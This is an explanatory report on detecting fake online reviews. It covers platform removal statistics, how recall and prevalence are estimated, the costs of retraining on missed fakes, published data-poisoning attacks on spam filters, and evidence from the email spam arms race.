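Timing can help in the same way. After new models came out, Lerman and colleagues found slightly more days on which a business received 20 to 99 unverified reviews. Across all the events they studied, the increase peaked around the third day. A burst alone is weak evidence, because 85% of the reviews in batches of 100 or more were verified, perhaps because businesses had invited their customers to post. A burst of unverified reviews that all make the same unusual complaint would be much more suspicious. But Yao and colleagues warned that software can also control when reviews appear, so fraudsters can use it to avoid bursts.

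Combining different kinds of evidence doesn't help if they all implicate the same innocent people. The Yelp reviews that Gambetti and Han's detector flagged came from accounts with an average of 33 earlier reviews, compared with 44 for the rest. Fraudsters may have been using newer accounts, or honest newcomers may write short, simple reviews that the detector misclassifies as GPT-3's. Somebody would have to investigate the accounts to find out which.

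## Can a platform know how many fake reviews it misses?

Platforms do investigate reviews and accounts, and some publish how many fakes they remove. Trustpilot removed 7.8 million fake reviews in 2025, or 11% of the 70 million submitted. Business Quarter's *AI discovery increases scrutiny of review integrity* (2026) reports that automated detection accounted for 91% of the removals. This is not recall, the share of all fakes that were caught, because it leaves out the fakes Trustpilot missed. NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026) reports that automated systems caught more than 90% of the fake feedback, which could be mistaken for recall. Trustpilot also has more than 200 specialists for complex cases, who presumably account for the other 9% of removals, about 700,000 reviews. If Trustpilot dismissed all the specialists, the automated share would rise to 100%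 even if the software caught no more fakes.

### What removal figures leave out

To calculate its recall, Trustpilot would need to know how many fake reviews it left up. If all 7.8 million removals were correct, recall would be 7.8 million divided by the sum of 7.8 million and the number of missed fakes.

| Fakes missed | Recall | Fake share of all 70 million submissions | Fake share of the 62.2 million left up |
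|---|---|---|---|
| 0.87 million | 90% | 12% | 1.4% |
| 7.8 million | 50% | 22% | 12.5% |
| 23.4 million | 25% | 45% | 38% |

Trustpilot's published figures are consistent with every row and with some removals being mistaken. If a tenth of the removed reviews were genuine, recall in the middle row would be 47%.

A rising total is no easier to interpret. Trustpilot removed 4.5 million fake reviews in 2024, according to TechInformed, and SalesTechStar's *Trustpilot Trust Report* gives a total of 61 million reviews posted that year. The share removed rose from about 7% in 2024 to 11% in 2025. Fraudsters may have submitted more fakes, the detector may have caught a larger share of them, or Trustpilot may have lowered its threshold and removed more genuine reviews along with the fakes.

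Other companies disclose even less. Amazon reported blocking more than 250 million suspected fake reviews in 2023 and more than 275 million in 2024, but for 2025 it gave only "hundreds of millions". It did not give the number of reviews submitted alongside any of these figures. *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps* (Samantaray, 2026) reports that Google Maps blocked or removed 292 million reviews in 2025 and published more than 1 billion. The blocked or removed reviews make up about 23% of the total, but they cover every breach of Google's policies, including those unrelated to fraud.

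Outsiders can count only the reviews that appear and then vanish. *Google Maps businesses lose 1.95% of new reviews in 7 days* (Rijo, 2026) describes a study that did this. The study also found that reviews naming staff disappeared at 1.01 times the rate of others, despite a rule Google introduced in April. Google may not have been enforcing the rule, or it may have been blocking most of the offending reviews before anyone could see them, and deletion counts can't show which.

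EU law now requires large social media platforms to report on their moderation twice a year, including its recall, using a standard template from the European Commission. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the first reports to use the template. Facebook reported 100% accuracy, after rounding, and 52% recall for its automated moderation. YouTube reported 98.9% accuracy and 0.15% recall for user content. If YouTube measured both on the same material, only about 1.1% of it broke the rules, and a system that flagged nothing would have been just as accurate. These figures cover all kinds of banned content, not fake reviews, and each depends on the platform's own estimate of what it missed.

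### How platforms find out about their misses

A platform later discovers some of the fakes it missed, but only among reviews that somebody had a reason to check. This produces selective labels, which exist only for the checked reviews and misrepresent the rest.

Complaints are the easiest way for a platform to learn about fake reviews it missed. A sole trader told Which? about 11 fake negative reviews that arrived on two dates and cut the business's Facebook rating from five stars to below three. The trader and loyal customers reported them, but Facebook replied that the reviews didn't breach its standards. A business that has bought positive reviews for itself will not report them, and shoppers are unlikely to notice. In an experiment described by UCLA Anderson Review, people repeatedly trusted products whose sellers had bought reviews and were suspicious of honest ones.

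Suppose a detector removes 1,000 fakes and misses another 1,000, of which 800 are paid praise and 200 are attacks on rivals. Businesses report 60% of the missed attacks, and shoppers report 2% of the missed praise. The platform then knows of 120 missed attacks and 16 missed praise reviews. It would conclude that 88% of its misses are attacks, when the true figure is 20%. It would also calculate its recall as 1,000 out of 1,136, or 88%, instead of 50%. If it retrained the detector on the misses it knew about, the detector would learn mostly about attacks.

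Investigators who buy fake reviews already know which ones are fake, so they don't have to detect them. Which? invented a business called Gold Lion Labs and bought reviews for it from a broker found through Google. Nineteen reviews appeared on Google within a week. Trustpilot had 19 five-star reviews within three weeks, which gave the business a score of 4.6 in a category that averaged 3.6. Two reviewers posted the same French text, which translates as "This is a fake company and fake reviews. Five stars!!!"

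If investigators record how many reviews they bought and how many stayed up, they can calculate recall for that broker's reviews. Recall may be quite different for a broker who doesn't advertise, or for a seller who recruits a few relatives. These test purchases also involve no real product, so investigators can learn little from them about reviews by refunded customers.

When a broker is exposed, investigators find many more fakes at once. Sometimes this happens by accident, as with the records of paid Amazon reviews that FOX6 reported on in *Massive database of fake Amazon reviews exposed*. Investigators can also follow the accounts that post reviews. Which? found 168 businesses that the same 19 Facebook profiles had reviewed, in places as far apart as west London and Texas. But this works only if fraudsters reuse accounts. On Trustpilot, Which? found a business with 974 reviews where 91%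 of the five-star ratings came from people who had never reviewed anything else, so following those accounts wouldn't lead to other reviews.

### Estimating the total with an imperfect detector

Researchers can estimate how common fakes are without identifying any particular one. Ott, Cardie and Hancock (2012), in *Estimating the Prevalence of Deception in Online Review Communities*, adapted a method from medicine, where doctors may have only an unreliable test for a disease. It takes the share of reviews that a detector flags and corrects for the detector's mistakes:

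true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

The false-positive rate is the share of genuine reviews that the detector flags. If a detector has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%, and it flags 14.8% of all reviews, the true share of fakes is (14.8 − 10) ÷ (90 − 10), or 6%.

The two error rates are hard to measure. Ott and colleagues applied the method to five-star reviews of Chicago hotels on six sites, using a detector trained on the commissioned hotel reviews from 2011. They measured its recall on those commissioned fakes. For the false-positive rate, they drew 400 random reviews from each site and treated them all as genuine. Some were probably fake, and any of these that the detector correctly flagged were counted as false positives. This may be why the formula often gave a negative share of fakes.

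A second version of the method allowed for uncertainty in both rates and kept the estimate between 0% and 100%. It estimated that about 2% of reviews on Hotels.com and 6% on TripAdvisor were fake. Ott and colleagues acknowledged that nobody could check these estimates, and they put more weight on the differences between sites.

The recall figure is probably the less reliable of the two. Mukherjee's team later found that a classifier trained on the same commissioned fakes caught only about a third of the hotel reviews that Yelp had filtered. If recall in the example above were a third instead of 90%, the same flagged share of 14.8% would mean 21% of reviews were fake.

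### From Facebook groups to the whole of Amazon

Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns*, had better evidence about one kind of fraud, reviews by real people whom sellers recruit to buy and praise a product. They wanted regulators and journalists to be able to find these reviewers without a platform's private data. They tested their method on recruited reviewers they could identify by other means, and on products that sellers had promoted in Facebook broker groups.

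*Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (2024), an earlier study with some of the same authors, drew on the same Facebook groups as He's team. Every seller observed in those groups was buying positive reviews, so the data provide no evidence about attacks on rivals.

The new method found 92.2% of the known recruited reviewers. Of the 100 bursts of reviews it ranked most suspicious, 87 were for products the researchers had independently seen in recruitment campaigns. Overgoor and colleagues then applied it to a large collection of Amazon reviews from 2023. They estimate that about one in eight five-star reviews from verified purchases, and nearly one in five of all five-star reviews, "sit within high-evidence coordinated-recruitment structures".

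The 92.2% is the recall for reviewers recruited in the places that researchers were watching. Sellers who recruit by email or with a card in the parcel may leave different traces. Recall also doesn't account for false positives, since a method that flagged every reviewer on Amazon would have a recall of 100%.

We can use the hotel study's formula to estimate roughly how much false positives could matter, if we assume the 92.2% applies to reviews as well as reviewers. The method flagged about 12.5% of verified five-star reviews. The true share of recruited reviews would be 13.6% if the method never flagged an honest review, 8.6% if it flagged 5% of honest reviews, and 3% if it flagged 10% of them.

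The check on the top 100 bursts is good evidence that the method works on the most blatant campaigns. The 13 unmatched bursts may also be fraudulent, because their sellers could have recruited elsewhere. But precision is probably much higher among the 100 most suspicious bursts than among the many thousands of weaker cases in an estimate for all of Amazon. Precision also depends on which products the method searches. The earlier study's collection had about 1,500 products from recruitment campaigns and 2,714 competitors, so a random pick from it would be right 36% of the time.

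The two headline estimates are also hard to reconcile. If a fifth of the five-star reviews were unverified, about 45% of those would have to belong to recruitment structures to raise the overall share from one in eight to nearly one in five. That figure is surprisingly high, because recruits who really buy the product would normally leave verified reviews. Unverified reviews may include other kinds of fraud. The method may also flag prolific honest reviewers, who could review many of the same products because they belong to the same free-sample scheme.

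Even a correctly identified structure can contain honest reviews, because a product with a recruitment campaign also has ordinary customers, and recruited reviewers sometimes buy things for themselves. "One in eight" is therefore better read as the share of reviews that deserve a closer look. *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (2026), which also uses Amazon data, does not estimate how common fraud is. It had no labels for past reviewers and did not assume that unlabelled reviewers were honest.

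### Why published estimates differ so much

Estimates of the share of reviews that are fake range from 4% to more than 30%, according to UCLA Anderson Review. An Amazon spokesperson told BuzzFeed News that inauthentic reviews made up less than 1% of all reviews on the site in one month, but BuzzFeed News pointed out that this figure included only the fakes Amazon had identified.

| Source | Figure | What it is a share of |
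|---|---|---|
| Amazon, via BuzzFeed News | under 1% | Amazon reviews in one month, counting only identified fakes |
| Ott and colleagues | 2% and 6% | Five-star Chicago hotel reviews on Hotels.com and TripAdvisor |
| Trustpilot | 11% | Reviews submitted in 2025, counting only removals |
| Overgoor and colleagues | about 12.5% | Verified five-star Amazon reviews |
| Luca and Zervas | 20% | Yelp reviews in 2013, using Yelp's filter as a proxy |
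| Samantaray | about 23% | Google Maps reviews in 2025, counting all policy breaches |

The estimates differ largely because they count different things. Trustpilot's 11% is a share of submitted reviews, but most shoppers care about the reviews that stay up. In the middle row of the recall table, fakes made up 22% of submissions but 12.5% of the reviews left up. Posting is also easier on some sites than others. When Ott and colleagues collected their reviews, Hotels.com required a booking and TripAdvisor didn't, so the gap between 2% and 6% may reflect a real difference in how common fakes were.

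Amazon has also said that over 99% of the products its customers view have only authentic reviews. This is harder to reconcile with the estimate of one in eight, because that many verified five-star reviews would be difficult to fit into the remaining 1% of products, even allowing for honest reviews caught up in the recruitment structures. But Amazon can exclude only the products it knows have fake reviews, and He's team found that the reviews Amazon deleted had typically been up for weeks. During that time, the products would presumably have counted among the 99%.

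### What random audits could add

A platform could avoid much of this guesswork by auditing a random sample of the reviews its detector let through. An auditor would investigate each review in the sample, then use the share found to be fake to estimate the total missed. Random selection matters because it gives paid praise the same chance of being checked as an attack that somebody complained about.

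The sample needn't be large. Suppose an auditor checked 1,000 of the 62.2 million reviews that Trustpilot left up in 2025. If 14 were fake, Trustpilot's recall would be about 90% (95% confidence range roughly 84% to 94%). If 125 were fake, recall would be about 50% (46% to 54%). The auditor would also need a random sample of the removed reviews to estimate how many were genuine.

A platform could do this itself, but it might not want to publish the answer. *Misinformation and Mistrust* (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2025) simulates the effects of fake reviews using an economic model of Amazon. It finds that fakes ultimately harm both shoppers and the platform, but that the platform has limited incentives to police them. That is a reason to have an outsider choose the sample and report the result. Regulators already examine platforms in other ways, but a fine doesn't provide an error rate. In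 March 2026, for example, Italy's competition authority fined Trustpilot €4 million over the authenticity and representativeness of its reviews, a decision Trustpilot said it would appeal.

The weak point of an audit is the investigation of each review. Ott's student judges did little better than guessing, so an auditor who only read the reviews could not reliably count the fakes. Asking for proof of purchase would expose someone who had never bought the product, but not a refunded customer, who has a real receipt and whose refund the platform has no record of. A later verdict on a review may also differ from the first, as happened with thousands of Yelp reviews.

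An auditor who misses fakes makes the detector look better than it is. If 12.5% of the reviews left up were fake and the auditor recognised only 40% of those, the audit would find 5%. Trustpilot's recall would then appear to be 71% instead of 50%. Mixing in fake reviews bought for the purpose would measure how many the auditor recognises, but only for the kinds of fake that somebody had thought to buy.

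Letting the auditor answer "don't know" would be more honest. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 reviews proved fake, 700 proved genuine, and the other 270 came from real buyers whose payments nobody could trace. Between 3% and 30% of the reviews left up would then be fake, and Trustpilot's recall could be anywhere from 29% to 81%. Checking more reviews in the same way would hardly narrow these ranges, but access to payment records might.

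## What happens when a platform chases the fakes it missed?

A platform without random audits still hears about some of its detector's failures, and the obvious response is to fix each one. False-negative chasing, a term with no settled technical meaning, is repeatedly changing a detector to catch the fakes it most recently missed. The platform might add a rule, add training examples or lower the threshold. Any of these can be sensible, but they become a problem when missed fakes are the only mistakes that prompt a change.

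*Beware of False Positive Accumulation* gives a developer's first-hand account of this problem in payment fraud. The developer helped build a model that refused suspicious transactions. Every fraud it missed led to a chargeback (a forced refund) and a fee, with a far steeper penalty if chargebacks became too common. After launch the team could easily see these misses, and each batch prompted another campaign to reduce them. Refusing a good customer also cost money, but that mistake was much harder to notice. As the data-management site Dataversity explains, once a model blocks a transaction, nobody learns whether it was genuine, so the harm to honest customers can grow unseen.

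Review platforms have the same problem. A restaurant hit by ten fake one-star reviews will complain, but a customer may never find out that the platform removed their genuine review of a kettle.

### How one fix leads to the next miss

Facebook's engineers described the cycle from the platform's side. Stein, Chen and Mangla (2011), in *Facebook Immune System*, wrote about the software that protected the site from phishing, fake accounts and spam, which by then was making 25 billion checks a day. They divided the contest into four phases:

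- **Attack:** the attacker operates undetected.
- **Detect:** the platform has noticed and is preparing a response.
- **Defense:** the response works, and the attacker may not have realised yet.
- **Mutate:** the attacker looks for a way round it, and then the cycle starts again.

In their main example, phishers used hijacked accounts to send hundreds of friends a link to a page that stole passwords. The subject lines were predictable, so Facebook filtered on the text and on the number of messages. The phishers broke up the text with punctuation, formatting code and images, and spread the messages over different channels. Facebook then turned to users' spam reports, signs of obfuscation, and IP addresses, which identify the internet connections the messages came from. The phishers now needed proxies around the world or botnets (networks of hijacked computers) to get past the IP checks. Facebook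 defeated this attack, but similar ones kept coming. The fraudsters in the earlier three-feature example also adapted as the platform changed its rule, first rewording their reviews and then buying established accounts.

Stein and colleagues wanted to shorten the Attack and Detect phases and lengthen Defense and Mutate until attacks were no longer profitable. They didn't expect to end the cycle. One way to lengthen Defense was to hide the response by leaving phishing messages visible to the suspected phisher but not to the intended victims. (A review site could show a removed review only to its author, though a broker could check from a second account.) To lengthen Mutate, Facebook favoured features that were hard for an attacker to change, such as IP addresses, over easily changed text.

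They also put speed ahead of accuracy. They preferred a 2% false-positive rate today, on an attack affecting 1,000 users, to a 1% rate tomorrow, when it affected 100,000. If the rates apply to those users, that means 20 mistakes instead of 1,000. This makes sense for phishing, because each hijacked account helps to hijack others. In one attack they graphed, the volume had grown rapidly by the time Facebook detected it in the eighth hour. Reading a fake review doesn't make someone post fake reviews, so a review platform usually has time to check how a patch would affect genuine reviews.

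### What a lower threshold costs

Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 reviews, of which 10% are fake. Its detector catches 80% of the fakes and removes 1% of the genuine reviews. After complaints about missed fakes, the platform lowers the threshold for removal, and the detector now catches 90% of the fakes but removes 5% of the genuine reviews. Fraudsters then adapt until the detector again catches only 80% of the fakes.

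| | Fakes caught | Genuine reviews removed | Precision | Fake share of reviews left up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 80,000 | 9,000 | 90% | 2.2% |
| Lower threshold, before fraudsters adapt | 90,000 | 45,000 | 67% | 1.2% |
| Lower threshold, after they adapt | 80,000 | 45,000 | 64% | 2.3% |

At first the platform loses 3.6 genuine reviews for each extra fake it catches. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Once the fraudsters adapt, the platform catches no more fakes than it did originally but loses 36,000 more genuine reviews. Shoppers are then slightly worse off than at the start, because the site has just as many fakes and fewer genuine reviews.

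The platform probably won't want to go back to the original threshold. If fraudsters got past the lower threshold by making their reviews look less suspicious, the original one would now catch fewer than 80% of the fakes. Going back would bring many new complaints, while few people would notice the 36,000 genuine reviews that stayed up. Lowering the threshold again is the easier decision.

Adding rules can have the same effect more gradually. If ten rules each independently flag a random 0.5% of genuine reviews, together they flag about 4.9%, or 44,000 of the 900,000. A rule keeps flagging genuine reviews after fraudsters have learned to avoid it.

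### What goes wrong when the latest misses become the lesson

Retraining on known misses introduces the bias of selective labels, so a detector that learns mostly from reported attacks on rivals may start flagging honest complaints. Extra examples also can't make up for evidence the detector doesn't have. Zdziarski (2008), in *Is your spam filter really adaptive?*, recalled that filter makers had expected the contest with spammers to end once filters could learn from each message a user marked as spam. This approach worked for several years, but the filters still split messages into words by fixed rules, and spammers found ways to defeat the splitting, such as putting their text in an image. Marking more image spam didn't help much if the filter couldn't extract the words. Similarly, adding thousands of refunded customers' reviews to Amazon's training data wouldn't give the detector any record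 of the refunds.

A platform that concentrates on the latest fakes can also lose its ability to catch older kinds. It might delete a rule that hasn't caught anything for months, perhaps to stop it removing genuine reviews. But the rule may have caught nothing because it was still deterring fraudsters. If so, they can return to the old method once the rule is gone, as they did with copied wording in the three-feature example.

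A detector updated to catch new fakes can get worse at catching old ones. Researchers call this "catastrophic forgetting" and have measured it in malware detectors. *Retrofit* (2025) reports that a detector updated using only each new batch of data kept up with new malware better than one trained only on early data, but forgot older patterns badly. *ADAPT* (2025) found more mixed results after retraining two types of detector every month and testing the final versions on the first year of test data. On one collection of Android apps, both types did worse on the old samples than their earlier versions had. On another, the final neural network did better than its earlier versions. A platform can test for this risk by keeping old fakes and running each new detector on them.

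A theoretical result also suggests that it matters how far back a platform looks when it learns from attacks. *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) models a defender who responds only to past attacks, against an attacker who knows the defender's whole strategy. It proves that this defender can compete with the best fixed defence set up in advance, provided that the defender learns from past attacks in general and doesn't overreact to the last one. A review site, though, can learn only from the attacks it discovers.

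### How an attacker can poison the training data

Retraining on new fakes also gives attackers a way to influence the detector. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) showed how badly this could damage SpamBayes, a free email filter with over 700,000 downloads. Their attacker wanted the filter to block genuine mail, either so that the victim would switch it off or so that a particular message would not arrive.

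SpamBayes gives each word a score based on how often it appears in the two kinds of training mail:

score of word *w* = share of spam containing *w* ÷ (share of spam containing *w* + share of genuine mail containing *w*)

The spam filter moves the scores of rarely seen words towards a preset value, then combines the scores of the most telling words in a message into a total between 0 and 1. By default, it labels a message genuine if the total is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" in between.

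Suppose a spam filter is trained on 5,000 spam and 5,000 genuine messages, and the word "invoice" appears in 5 of the spam messages and 50 of the genuine ones. Its score is 0.09, a strong sign of a genuine message. An attacker then sends 100 messages that contain "invoice" along with most other English words. The recipient correctly marks them as spam and retrains the filter. "Invoice" now appears in 105 of 5,100 spam messages, and its score rises to 0.67. The same thing happens to thousands of other words, so ordinary mail begins to look like spam even though every label in the training data is correct.

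Nelson and colleagues tested this "dictionary attack" on a public collection of spam and genuine mail based on messages from the energy company Enron. They trained the filter on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and added attack messages containing the 90,000 most common words from Usenet discussion groups. When 1% of the training messages came from the attacker, the filter misclassified 36% of genuine mail. A standard English dictionary did less damage because it lacked the slang and misspellings in real messages.

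The 1% figure understates the attack's size because the messages were very long. At 2%, the attack contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail, which implies roughly three times as many at 1%.

A "focused attack" needs far fewer words. A company bidding for a contract might send the customer spam containing a rival's name, products and staff, so that the filter blocks the rival's bid. In tests on 20 target messages, 300 attack messages changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets, even when the attacker guessed only 30% of the words in each. A later paper by the same team, *Misleading Learners* (2009), added an attack that got spam into the inbox.

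The team tried two defences against the original attacks. One, "Reject On Negative Impact", tests each new message before the filter learns from it. It trains a small filter on 20 messages with and without the new one, compares the two versions on another 50 messages, and repeats this five times with different samples. If adding the new message harms the results too much, the defence leaves it out of the training data. In a preliminary test it rejected every dictionary-attack message and none of 120 ordinary spam messages. But it couldn't recognise focused attacks, because those target a message that hasn't arrived yet and so may not harm the filter's results on the 50 test messages.

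The other defence resets the two thresholds after each round of training. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and genuine mail, so higher thresholds might still separate them. With this defence the filter never classified genuine mail as spam, but it marked nearly all the spam "unsure", even when the attacker controlled only 1% of the training mail. The user would have to sort that spam by hand.

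For these attacks to work on a review site, several things would have to be true:

- **The attacker's reviews reach the training data with the "fake" label.** Email users supply that label themselves, but on a review site a person would have to report the reviews or the platform would have to catch them. Training only on the detector's mistakes wouldn't necessarily keep them out, since Nelson and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to design messages that the current filter misses.
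- **The attacker's share is large enough.** In a training set of 1,000,000 reviews, 1% is 10,000. If the platform retrains mainly on 2,000 recent misses, 1% is only 20. Chasing could therefore make poisoning much cheaper.
- **The detector relies heavily on individual words.** Poisoned wording would matter less to a detector that also uses purchase records and the reviewer network.
- **The attack fits into normal reviews.** A review containing 90,000 words would be absurdly easy to spot. A focused attack is more plausible, such as obvious fakes full of the phrases that a rival's real customers use.

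### Genuine reviewers who lose their reviews

Platforms have sometimes admitted to removing genuine reviews after tightening their detectors. In February 2023, Google said its protections had removed more legitimate reviews than expected from some "Local Guides", who contribute regularly to Google Maps, and promised to restore the reviews over the following weeks (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google Local Review Filters Removed Many Legit Reviews, Google Restoring Reviews*, 2023). Near Media's *Google on a Review Takedown Tear* describes another rise in complaints from businesses about lost reviews. It treats such complaints, along with complaints about fakes that Google missed, as a good indication of how aggressive the filter is at the time.

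A case from July 2026 is better documented. Shopify, which provides software for online shops, runs a store where merchants can buy and review add-on apps. In *Strengthening trust in App Store reviews* (2026), Shopify announced that it would use more signals to detect untrustworthy reviews, both old and new. It warned that honest apps might lose reviews too, because fraudsters often review unrelated apps to make their accounts look normal. Removing such reviews isn't necessarily a mistake, even when the app is honest.

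But within two weeks, a Shopify staff member wrote on the company's forum that "some merchant reviews were incorrectly unpublished" and that Shopify was correcting the error. In *Destroying trust in App Store reviews* (2026), the developer of a ticketing app described comparing old notification emails with the live page to find out which reviews were missing. The app had gone from about 42 reviews to 34. The missing ones included a five-star review from a merchant who had used the app for six years and was still selling tickets through it, while every critical review remained. Shopify later restored most of the app's lost reviews, but other developers were still waiting for theirs.

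Another developer, in *Review apocalypse*, reported losing more than 60 reviews, or 17% of the total, and said that 48% of the lost reviews came from merchants on Shopify's plan for large businesses. The developer suspected that the detector had flagged bursts of reviews, because the developer's company asked its best customers for reviews only two or three times a year and honest reviews therefore arrived in batches. A competitor gained reviews during the purge despite a very suspicious pattern in which 32% of its reviews came within an hour of installation, compared with 0.3% for the developer's app.

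These developers had a commercial interest in getting their reviews back, and people who lost nothing had little reason to post. A long-standing customer could also have received something in return for a review. The admission by Shopify's staff is the strongest evidence that genuine reviewers were affected, but it gives no number.

Google publishes much larger numbers, though they cover photos and edits as well as reviews. The *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) counts 43.3 million actions that Google took on its own initiative against content on Maps in the first half of 2025. Google reversed 1,301,179 decisions on appeal and upheld 814,957. So 61% of the appeals it decided succeeded, about twice the 30% that the European Commission gives for all platforms since the EU's rules took effect.

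People are more likely to appeal if they have a good case, so the 61% isn't the share of all removals that were wrong. The reversals equal only about 3% of the 43.3 million actions, but that could understate the error rate. Many people don't appeal, and Google allows appeals for only some kinds of violation, according to its help page *Appeal Maps user-generated content policy enforcement actions*.

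Google also had people check a random sample of contributions to Maps. They agreed with 88% of the automated decisions (81% to 92% allowing for the margin of error), including 93% for English and 72% for Maltese. A random sample avoids the bias in appeals, but the 12% they disagreed with includes both wrongly removed contributions and bad ones that Google left up, so it doesn't give a false-positive rate either.

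Complaints can also cause false positives. In the same six months, Google received 930,825 notices alleging defamation on Maps. It processes some requests to remove reviews automatically, and later changed 0.26% of those automated removals on appeal. The low figure may mean that nearly all the complaints were justified, or that few reviewers appealed. Businesses have an incentive to report honest bad reviews, so if a platform adds every reported review to its training data as a missed fake, its detector will learn to flag some honest reviews.

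### When chasing works

A review platform has to do some chasing, because any trick that fools its detector will keep working if the detector is never updated. *Challenges faced while training an AI to combat abuse* compares a classifier for photos of animals with one for phishing pages. Animals will look much the same for centuries, so one set of labelled photos is enough. Phishing pages change drastically, so the operator has to keep retraining on fresh examples.

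Quick patches also work against fraudsters who don't adapt, and there seem to be many of them. Most of the app-store fraudsters whose accounts Rahman and colleagues studied repeatedly used the same accounts together and rarely posted low ratings. A rule against such obvious patterns could remove many fakes before anyone found a way round it.

Fraudsters who adapt may still have to spend more. For the $25 product in the earlier example, a patch that added $5 to the cost of a review would raise the break-even point from 2.4 extra sales to about 3. Some sellers will give up, and recall doesn't count the fakes they never submit. Suppose the lower threshold in the table had driven away half the fakes, leaving 50,000. With recall back at 80%, the platform would still be removing 45,000 genuine reviews, but 10,000 fakes would get through instead of 20,000. The fake share of the reviews left up would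 again be 1.2%.

A platform needs to patch its detector before a fake review earns back its cost. According to *Review Manipulation and Filtering on Digital Platforms* (2026), a study of apps, manipulated reviews raise an app's sales ranking within a week of posting, even when they are negative, and the effects can take up to six months to disappear. A rule that removes a campaign's reviews after two days could make the campaign unprofitable.

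Narrow rules are usually safer than a lower threshold. If a rule against one copied phrase catches 5,000 fakes and removes 50 genuine reviews, it is worth having even if it works for only a month. After that, the platform can switch the rule off but keep the fakes it caught for testing, so that it notices if the trick returns.

To know whether a patch is narrow, the platform has to measure how it affects genuine reviews. Facebook did something similar by exempting a small "holdout" group of users from each response. When its software labelled a friend request to someone in this group as unwanted, Facebook still delivered the request and could see whether that person rejected it. A review platform could leave up a random sample of the reviews that a new rule flags. It would have to investigate them as in an audit, because shoppers' reactions wouldn't reveal which ones were fake.

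## What does the record of email spam filters show about arms races?

Email offers a much longer record of this contest than the handful of attacks Facebook's engineers described, because people have saved both old spam and old filters. A researcher can run a filter from 2002 on spam from 2010, which no outsider can do with the private detectors of Amazon or Yelp. Several later studies tried to measure how often spammers adapted to filters, which Fawcett hadn't done.

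### Old filters on new spam

*Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues, 2010) is the most direct attempt to study this arms race. The study used SpamAssassin, a free filter with several hundred rules, each of which checks for one trick, such as misspelling "Viagra". Each rule a message matches adds to its score, and the filter marks the message as spam if the score passes a threshold, usually 5.

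The team ran each of six SpamAssassin releases, dating from 2002 to 2009, on 2,223,353 spam messages that had reached trap addresses between March 1998 and February 2010. Nobody uses a trap address for real mail, so whatever arrives there is almost certainly spam. The team switched off the rules that relied on outside information, such as lists of known spamming computers, because they couldn't get old copies of all those lists.

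SpamAssassin's developers changed its rules quickly. Of the 655 rules in the October 2002 release, only 308 remained in July 2003, alongside 283 new ones.

Calais Guerra and colleagues then worked out which release matched the most rules for each message. Release 3.2.0, from January 2007, was the best match for more than 65% of the spam from 2006 but for less than 30% of the spam from 2007. Every release except the first did best on spam from the year before it came out. They concluded that spammers began to drop their tactics as soon as a new release could detect them.

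Older releases still matched some spam better than the newest one did. In early 2010 the newest release was the best match for 60% of spam and release 3.2.0 for more than 15%, which leaves up to a quarter for the four older ones. Calais Guerra and colleagues think several generations of spam were circulating at once, because some spammers adopted new tricks early while others kept using old mailing software or still believed in the old tricks. Release 3.2.0's share was also growing again, perhaps because spammers had noticed that its successor was worse at detecting some of their earlier tactics.

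The fall from 65% to 30%, though, comes from a comparison between releases, in which release 3.2.0 could do worse without missing any more spam. One of the other releases was 3.3.0, whose developers had seen two more years of spam. A second analysis, which sorted the messages by which releases flagged them, better indicates how much spam each release caught.

| Kind of spam | Share of the archive | Release 3.2.0 (2007) caught | Release 3.3.0 (2009) caught |
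|---|---|---|---|
| "Classical" spam that every release mostly caught | 41% | 98% | 97% |
| Spam that only the last two releases caught reliably | 36% | 100% | 99% |
| Spam that only the last release caught reliably | 12% | 0% | 100% |
| Spam that was hard for every release | 11% | 33% | 0% |

By these figures, release 3.2.0 would have caught about 80% of the whole archive and release 3.3.0 about 87%, compared with 30% for the 2002 release. The first two kinds still made up roughly 70% of spam in 2010, so most spam that year was of a kind that a three-year-old filter could catch.

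The third kind looks more like adaptation. It made up less than 10% of spam every year until 2007, when release 3.2.0 came out, and then grew. The fourth kind was common mainly before 2002. Calais Guerra and colleagues suspect that some earlier release had caught it and that the developers later dropped the rules because such spam had become rare. By 2010 its share was slowly rising again. A review platform that deletes rules because they have stopped catching anything risks a similar return of old kinds of fake review.

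### Tricks that died out and tricks that survived

Pu and Webb had studied the same archive in 2006, using a single release of SpamAssassin to follow individual tricks over time. The two main patterns they described were *extinction*, in which a trick's share of spam falls to zero or nearly zero, and *co-existence*, in which spammers keep using a trick even though filters can detect it.

Their example of extinction was the trick of breaking up words with invisible code in HTML, the language of web pages. The trick became common in 2003 and then slowly declined. Pu and Webb thought filters had driven it out. Calais Guerra and colleagues found that SpamAssassin's rules against it first appeared in June 2004, and they took this as support. But the decline had begun by the end of 2003, about six months earlier. Other filters may have caught the trick sooner, or spammers may have dropped it for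 another reason.

An example of co-existence was spammers' use of characters that email standards don't allow in the subject line. SpamAssassin added a rule against this in July 2003. Use of the trick dipped, then rose well above its earlier level, and fell only after 2008.

Calais Guerra and colleagues compared, across all the filter's rules, how common each spam trick was before and after the release that first detected it. Most tricks became rarer, but some spread.

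| Trick | Share of spam before the rule | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid imitation of a Microsoft Outlook message number | 23% | 1% |
| Subject line all in capitals | 13% | 1% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 1% | 5% |
| Sending computer introduces itself with a string of numbers | 2% | 9% |

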